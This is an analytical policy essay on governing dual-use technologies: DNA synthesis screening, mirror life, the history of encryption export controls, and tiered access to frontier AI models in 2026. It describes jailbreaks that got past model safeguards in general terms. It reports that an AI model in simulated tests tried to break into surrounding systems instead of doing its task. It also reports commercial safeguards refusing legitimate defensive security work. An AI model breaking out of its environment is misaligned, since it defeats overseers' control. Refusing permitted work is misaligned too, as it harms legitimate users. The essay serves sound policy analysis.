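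NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which takes effect in stages until October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers, which screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New ones may run a job only if a verified system has approved it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

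The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, approves of the design but objects that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers who serve only these buyers have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further doubts among scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that a customer could divide an order among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that laboratories already have many synthesizers, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get enough money for the job.

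According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants it to be hard by then for outsiders to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous order. A customer who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid detection altogether. This secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge how well the system works.

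Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis companies. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require it (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and the NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in 2027.

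A law requiring DNA synthesis screening has an unusual mix of supporters. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among those who signed an open letter for it, along with Nobel laureates, former security officials and DNA manufacturers. They may support it for different reasons. A manufacturer that already screens would gain from a rule that imposes the same cost on its competitors, and an AI company would gain from a safeguard that somebody else operates. They can agree on screening because it leaves almost all research unaffected and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular experiment is worth the risk.

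Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that such an alliance might give the industry too much influence over its regulator. She also expects American rules to spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on rules of their own.

### Access to biological data

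AI models trained on genetic sequences can suggest new ones, so the training data are another possible point of control. In 2026 several groups of specialists proposed restricting the riskiest data, such as information on human pathogens that would let someone train a more dangerous model. In a commentary for the NTI, Jaime Yassif favours tiers of access, with stricter security for riskier data, while most data would remain open to anyone. Her proposal covers the very large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce. It excludes infectious-disease data already online, because trying to remove them would probably fail and would harm research and public health.

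Controlling access to the data would also help protect open models. In 2025, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model that anyone can download, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. This omission protects less if the missing data are freely available, because other people can train the model further on them.

Advocates of open science have strong precedents. Since 1996 the large public genome laboratories have released sequences quickly and without conditions. When Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine makers began designing vaccines within days. An application process might have delayed them, and well-known universities in rich countries would probably pass it more easily than small hospital laboratories elsewhere. Other scientists also need the data behind a result to check it.

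Both sides can find some evidence in GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. It launched in 2008, after the dispute with Indonesia, and required users to identify themselves and credit the laboratories that supplied the data. These conditions persuaded some countries to share sequences they would otherwise have withheld. But researchers have complained that GISAID suspended their access without a clear explanation or an independent appeal. Conditions can increase sharing as long as users trust whoever enforces them.

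Yassif acknowledges that nobody has settled how broad the restrictions must be. If they cover only human pathogens, a model might learn something dangerous from other data, but much broader restrictions would strengthen the objections from open science. The restrictions would also fail if another country generated and published similar data. Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would protect genetic databases from intruders but would not create tiers of access.

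### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Immune systems recognise germs partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not affect it either.

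In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating such an organism and published a 299-page technical report with their evidence. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded creating one as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research. The group did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

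Scientists have since discussed mirror life at meetings in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that RAND published a strategy in July for stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating a mirror organism. The American policy, also from July, denies federal funding for such work in a footnote to its list of prohibited outcomes.

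Hardly anyone openly defends building a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" considers it a very bad idea. The disagreement is about how large the risk is and what a ban should cover. British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure could help it evade immunity but also make it harder for it to infect normal cells. Some scientists think a formal ban is premature. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of a mirror organism in the distant future should not stop research on mirror molecules.

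Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* judges that the moratorium has held, and gives five reasons: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, companies had invested nothing in creating the organisms, the research community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

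The best evidence that the norm against creating mirror organisms is real is that Adamala and others gave up projects they had wanted to pursue. The absence of violations is much weaker evidence, because nobody could break the rule today. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that the creation of a mirror organism is ten to thirty years away. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research was just as easy to obey until 2016.

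The norm will probably be tested first by research that stops short of creating a living cell. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make useful drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also be a step toward a complete mirror organism. A company that wanted one to make drugs could truthfully say it did not intend to create mirror life.

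## Encryption controls and their abandonment

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the key can read it. Anyone with a computer and a description of the method can use encryption, and unlike gene synthesis, it needs no special material that a supplier can refuse to sell. Governments classed strong encryption as a munition because it hides military plans and because reading other countries' messages had been one of their best sources of intelligence.

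The American government tried for more than twenty years to limit the spread of strong encryption. Its police and spies wanted to still be able to listen to criminals and foreign powers. Their opponents believed people have a right to talk in private and to publish mathematics. Software companies mainly wanted to sell their products abroad.

### Export limits

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that hardly anyone outside government used encryption before the 1970s. Then businesses began to send data between computers, and in 1976 academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such work. An NSA employee also warned an engineering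 society that its symposium on cryptography could violate arms export rules. Newspapers accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

In 1979 the NSA began discussing the problem openly with universities. They came to agree that some security review of research was legitimate, as long as it had limits.

Over the next two decades the government concentrated on products. A company needed permission to sell encryption abroad, and officials refused permission for strong products unless the authorities could obtain the keys. By the early 1990s the usual limit was a 40-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The table is based on a hypothetical machine that can try every 40-bit key in one second.

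| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 second | Most exported software in the early 1990s |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 18 hours | Exports allowed on conditions from late 1996 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 35,000 years | The Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10 billion billion years | Web browsers for American customers |

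In 1995 a French researcher needed eight days and a network of ordinary computers to break a message that a browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed stronger protection, and foreign firms not bound by the controls could sell it to them. Vermeer cites some evidence that American companies lost a significant share of the market.

### PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export limit. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal authorities began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. He risked prison until January 1996, when prosecutors closed the case without bringing charges.

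The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but the government could not recall the copies of PGP already in circulation. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. The government did not restrict exports of books, so a reader in Europe could buy one, scan the pages and rebuild the program, as volunteers did with a later version.

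### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration also tried offering people strong encryption that the government could still unlock. On 16 April 1993, the White House announced "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications", as quoted in ACM (1994), a report by the American computing society. The program offered better protection in return for government access, an exchange of the kind described under managed openness.

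The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls with a cipher designed by the NSA. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that this field held a copy of the key for that conversation, encrypted with a second key that belonged to the chip. Two government agencies each kept half of the second key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, decrypt the conversation's key and listen to the call.

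In 1994 Blaze found a way around this. The receiving chip checked the field only with a 16-bit checksum, a short number with 65,536 possible values that is calculated from the rest of the data. A user could generate random fields until one passed, which took about forty minutes on average with the hardware Blaze tested. The chips would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police would find no usable key in the field.

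The government's standards agency replied in NIST (1994) that the scheme still met its basic design objective and stressed that it was voluntary. The reply had some merit, since anyone determined to avoid wiretaps could have used other encryption. But being voluntary was also the scheme's main weakness, because criminals could ignore the chip and honest customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to pay for one whose keys the government held. Few people outside government bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 officials were promoting schemes in which private companies would hold the keys instead.

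### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers exchange ideas in source code as mathematicians do in equations. The government answered that a computer can run code, unlike an essay, and that it was regulating what the code could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

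In Bernstein's case, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein by two to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost a similar case in 1998. An appeals court revived it in April 2000 and agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether national security could justify the restrictions.

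The courts never settled whether the government may control exports of encryption code. But each ruling for the programmers made the restrictions harder to enforce, because officials could no longer count on winning the next case.

### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

In 1996 a committee of the National Academies, which included a former deputy director of the NSA, concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". That November President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 campaigners showed how little protection 56-bit keys gave by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

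By then many members of Congress supported bills to end the controls, and online trade was growing fast. In January 2000 the government let companies sell mass-market products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review. Programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government.

### What the controls achieved

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users still obtained it. The controls also slowed its use inside the United States, where it was always legal, partly because some companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. This evidence supports the claim that governments could not keep software from people determined to have it, which is narrower than the common conclusion that governments cannot control software.

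The controls probably delayed ordinary users' adoption of encryption by around five years, though the delay is hard to estimate. Public-key cryptography had been public for 24 years by 2000, but computers were slow for much of that time and few people shopped or banked online before the mid-1990s. The controls worked best on companies that sold finished products and wanted to stay within the law. They had little effect on published methods because nobody could take back the copies, and the same is true of open-weight AI models today.

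The policy looks poor by Commey's test of whom a restriction delays, since it delayed banks and shoppers more than spies or organised criminals. An intelligence agency might still favour it, because most people, including many whom the agency wants to overhear, use whatever protection comes with their telephone or browser. Weak defaults are therefore valuable to the agency even if careful targets escape. Outsiders cannot check how much the NSA gained, because the results are secret.

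To satisfy the export rules, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and many of these options remained after 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using them, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. In 2023, other researchers found a similar weakness in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries, and Vermeer links it to the same practice. Both groups proved that the attacks were possible, but the public record does not show how often criminals or spies had used them.

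### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers issue a secret "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain a means of access for lawful investigations. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts cloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them, and covered users outside Britain.

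Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that month. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, Apple keeps the keys to backups made without the feature and can answer valid legal requests for their contents. Its messaging service is still end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read the messages.

Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reports that the American government objected to the notice, and Britain withdrew it but later issued another for British users only. Apple is challenging the second notice too, arguing that any means of access would weaken security for everybody, since others might find and misuse it. According to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*, the Home Office says it does not want blanket access and that investigators would need a court's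 authorisation for each account.

Until November 2026 the government would not admit that the notice existed. On 19 November a tribunal confirmed that it did, and found that the government had not shown that confirming this would harm national security (The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*). The notice still stands.

Another British law, the Online Safety Act, contains powers to make companies scan encrypted messages. Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* (2026) found little interest in using them on private conversations. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, had threatened to leave the country if it had to comply.

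### The European Union and message scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them. The orders would have covered end-to-end encrypted services, which cannot read their users' messages. These services would have needed client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks each message before encrypting it.

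The European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted messages in 2023, but national governments could not agree among themselves. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired their meetings in the Council, proposed dropping compulsory scanning orders, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. A temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily lapsed in April 2026. In July governments and the Parliament revived it until April 2028, with an exemption for end-to-end encrypted services (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* adds that the new version rules out client-side scanning, which the old one permitted.

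Meister (2026) reported in June, in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, that negotiators had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. The Council and the Commission want companies to be free to scan everyone's unencrypted messages, while the Parliament would allow searches only of particular users, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover grooming and images not yet identified, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

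The agreement on encryption then began to weaken. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could let client-side scanning back in (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The talks were due to end on 8 December, but on 2 December it was unclear whether they would succeed.

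This dispute is partly about facts. In an open letter, more than 600 scientists wrote that nobody can yet build a detector of grooming or new abuse images with an error rate below a few percent (TechRadar's *Chat Control*). If a service scanned 100 million innocent pictures a day with a 2% error rate, it would wrongly flag two million of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against abuse images, considers some of the scientists' objections misconceptions. It also thinks that searching only known suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the abuse.

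People would still disagree about these searches even if the software never made an error. The president of the German bar association, for example, objects to searching people whom nobody suspects, and says that letting companies choose whether to search does not make the searches lawful. Someone who puts children's safety first, by contrast, might accept many errors.

The European Commission says that 85% of criminal investigations now depend on electronic evidence (Observador's *Comissão Europeia propõe roteiro para acesso de dados digitais de criminalidade* (2025)), and in 2025 it published a plan for lawful access. According to Security.NL's *Minister*, the Dutch justice minister maintains that the decryption part of the Commission's strategy concerns seized phones. His government also opposes making companies weaken encryption for all their users. People who disagree about privacy might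 accept a rule limited to seized phones, because it affects one suspect at a time. Such a rule would not help police who want to read messages as people send them.

### Rules without a settlement

The 1979 understanding was the only American arrangement in this history that the people it restricted had helped to shape. Vermeer thinks it broke down partly because officials stopped consulting the private sector. That may overstate what consultation could have done. In 1979 the NSA had to satisfy a few academics, but by 1995 it faced banks and software companies with large sums at stake.

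The companies and programmers subject to the export rules had never agreed to them, so the rules were not even a truce. They complied where they had to, and published, sued or lobbied whenever they could. The government could enforce the rules as long as few people objected on principle. Once a large industry also wanted the controls removed, the government abandoned them, within four years of the National Academies' report.

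The government did not treat its defeat as final either. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST later withdrew one that experts had long distrusted. This damaged trust in both agencies, including among engineers whose help the government needed to protect its own networks.

Britain has more leverage over Apple than the US government had over readers of a printed program, because Apple sells phones in Britain and must obey British law. But the British government could not get Apple's customers or its ally the United States to accept the order as legitimate. British users lost the stronger encryption in February 2025, and the tribunal does not expect to hear the main arguments about the order until 2027.

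## Who may use the most capable AI models

Once people had copied PGP, neither Phil Zimmermann nor the American government could take it back. A company that runs an AI model only on its own computers keeps much more control, because it can turn customers away, watch how they use the model, and switch it off. It can also keep others from using the model's trained parameters, or weights, as long as nobody leaks or steals them. But many developers publish their weights, and a published model is as hard to recall as PGP was.

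OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019. Its model GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August, while researchers looked for signs of misuse. By August two graduate students had rebuilt the full model using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published its own full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

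The company kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and let customers send it text over the internet. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, who had worked with Dafoe on whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders, called this approach structured access. He argued that it could preserve a model's safe uses without spreading its dangerous ones. Meta tried a middle course in February 2023 by sending the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied, but somebody posted them online within about a week. That July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba later became leading publishers of powerful open-weight models.

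### Forms of access in late 2026

| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run, study and modify their own copy | Stop publishing newer versions |
| Public service with safeguards | Send requests, some of which the service blocks | Change the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Vetted tier | Send requests with fewer blocks, usually for security work | The same, and also choose each user |

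A developer can offer one model in two of these forms. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the public safeguards use smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check requests and block those that look harmful. Classifiers can't determine why somebody wants to find flaws in a program, since a maintainer and a thief may type the same words. Anthropic therefore also blocks ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. This margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks only something that was probably harmless, a narrow one may unlock a particular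 harmful task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

In a vetted tier, the developer checks the user first and can then be more lenient with each request. This gives professional defenders the functions they need, but the developer has to decide whom to trust, and a small firm in a distant country is harder to vet than Microsoft.

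### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this to the model's general skill at understanding and changing complex software. A company cannot easily remove the ability to find these flaws without making the model a worse programmer.

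Anthropic alone decided who could use the model. It had not published a score above which it would restrict a model, but it judged that the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

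Everyone else had to wait, including most security researchers and nearly all the hospitals, banks and governments that attackers might target. Many still benefit indirectly. When Apple repairs a flaw, for example, every phone that installs the update is safer. An organisation that runs old or custom-built software gets no such update. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, although people everywhere depend on their products.

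### The June suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

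The government never published the order, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that every one could produce the same exploit. If so, the order did little to delay attackers seeking that exploit and clearly fails Commey's test of whom a restriction delays. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Officials may also have worried less about these flaws than about what else people might get past the safeguards.

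Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers a 2018 export control law the most likely basis for the order. That law lets the department send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

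Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. As written, the order excluded a Canadian engineer working on Anthropic's safeguards but allowed access to an American criminal. The order makes more sense as a way to protect a national asset. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar terms when he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

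On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to expand officials' early access to its most advanced models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

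Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. This is close to Waldron's point that people can obey a decision they think is wrong if they accept how the authorities reached it. Foreign users had no vote in the decision and could not dispute the reasons for it, which were secret.

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A company and a government could agree on a jailbreak's score even if they value security and commerce differently, but they would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model away from its users.

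### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had written down its test in advance. Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It is also "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

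OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach it. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

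OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then open it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses such requests from everyone else. In jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI adds classifiers to catch the rest.

Many of the people excluded are honest defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it intended in the long run, and to interrupt some legitimate work. Hugging Face had run into this problem in July, when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

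OpenAI's published threshold lets outsiders see what the company was looking for, which they couldn't do in June. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards sufficient and chose the testers. According to Fortune (2026), it also regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. It therefore gains when its model is known to be dangerous in the wrong hands and is available to paying customers. This is a good reason to have somebody else check OpenAI's assessment of Astra, though it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong.

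Limiting who may use a model also does not stop the model from acting without permission. In OpenAI's simulated tests with production safeguards off, Astra's predecessor tried in 56% of runs to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to reduce this danger, and the monitoring matters even when every customer is trustworthy.

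### What restriction buys

Restricting a model helps only until someone publishes an equally capable one. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this kind of gap an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner argues that the computing cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. In her view, a government can track the few companies that build the most advanced systems, but it will find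 it much harder to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from everyone who might misuse it. She concludes that trying to do so indefinitely would be invasive and would fail anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adaptation to complement controls on the models themselves.

According to Toner, the buffer begins when people can clearly forecast the ability, which may be before any model has it. The buffer therefore lasts for the time between that forecast and the first closed model with the ability, plus the time open models take to catch up. OpenAI's warning about Astra added less than a month to the buffer. The buffer for Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement, would have run out between early August and early November 2026.

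This is long enough for some defenders. A large software company can often write and distribute a repair within weeks. Other organisations have to find out which machines they own, test the repair and wait until they can shut systems down to install it. If they take nine months on average, and those that haven't finished have the same chance of finishing in any month, about 36% would be ready after four months and 54% after seven. Preparing for biological attacks takes longer. Toner suggests better vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and wider monitoring for disease, most of which would take years.

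The lag is also far shorter than the 1.72-year head start that did best with Commey's illustrative values. Developers could not provide a head start that long if open models match theirs in seven months. Commey assumed that adversaries need about a year on average to find a substitute, but the lag estimates suggest that some could download one sooner.

Both estimates are rough guides to any particular danger, because an average over many tasks can hide the difference between an ability that spreads in weeks and one that takes a year. Someone might steal a closed model before any open one catches up, or discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner mentions the second possibility, and doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived at once. She also restricts her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation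 would work against AI systems that escape human control.

The lag also depends on whether developers keep publishing their models. In November 2026, about when the buffer for Mythos Preview would have ended, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that China's main developers were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber skills. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If other developers do the same, the lag in hacking may grow even while open models keep up in other fields.

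### The case for open weights and the reply

The June suspension shows most clearly why some people want open weights. A foreign company that had built its services on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening because of another country's secret order, and had nowhere to appeal. It could have kept its services running with a downloaded model on its own computers. *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*, in The Indian Express, partly attributes growing American support for open models to Washington's abrupt restrictions on closed ones.

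Nearly all the most capable models come from the United States or China, so most other countries have to rely on companies that answer to one of those two governments. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on use abroad. Either government could therefore cut off a country that depends on closed models.

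Open weights also matter when people disagree about values. Every model reflects its developers' choices about what it should say and refuse. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that publishing the weights lets other people inspect and revise those choices. A religious school and a secular one could each adapt a model to its own views without first agreeing on what a good answer is. The company adds that without strong open models, the skills to train AI may end up in only a few laboratories. Outside researchers can also test an open model without its developer's permission.

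*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, gives the most weight to liberty. It argues that restricting open models is currently a greater risk than the models themselves, and that open models make it harder for governments to interfere with access to information.

Critics of publishing models reply that a developer cannot correct a mistake in a model after publishing it. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks, and the change applied to every user. Filters on a company's servers don't come with a downloaded copy, and users can train away many of the refusals built into the model itself. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. That does not show how many of the attacks would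 have failed without the model.

Open weights reduce dependence less than their supporters suggest. After Alibaba's decision, users still have their current Qwen models, but they cannot make Alibaba publish the next one. Large models also need expensive computers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, which few schools could run themselves. Still, keeping last year's model is much better than losing all access overnight, and the argument from dependence is the hardest for defenders of closed models to answer. A company's promise of reliable access would help only if foreign users believed that Washington would let the company keep it.

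### Staged paths to open weights

Thinking Machines Lab wants developers to ask whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A developer unsure of either answer could begin with a monitored service, let vetted defenders use the model, or allow customers to retrain it on the developer's own machines. The developer would widen access as evidence accumulated, choosing at each step "the most open option the evidence supports". A model too risky to publish today might become safe enough once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find.

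The company published the weights of Inkling, its first model, in July 2026. It had tested the model itself, hired four outside organisations to look for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and retrained the model to see how harmful it could become. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This was a fairly easy case because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company also has a commercial interest in publishing open models, because it earns money by helping customers adapt them.

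DeepSeek set out a more formal scheme on 3 December. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it one of three levels in each area.

| Level | Risk compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in a reference set | Allowed |
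| L2 | At or above that model, but below the most advanced models | Tests without guardrails, lasting safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Level with the most advanced models or beyond | Forbidden unless analysis shows a documented margin of safety |

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for DeepSeek's website does not cover downloads, and that the company has not withdrawn any particular model. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's management and staff. The company had recently commissioned an independent assessment of one of its models, but under the policy the company still makes the final decision.

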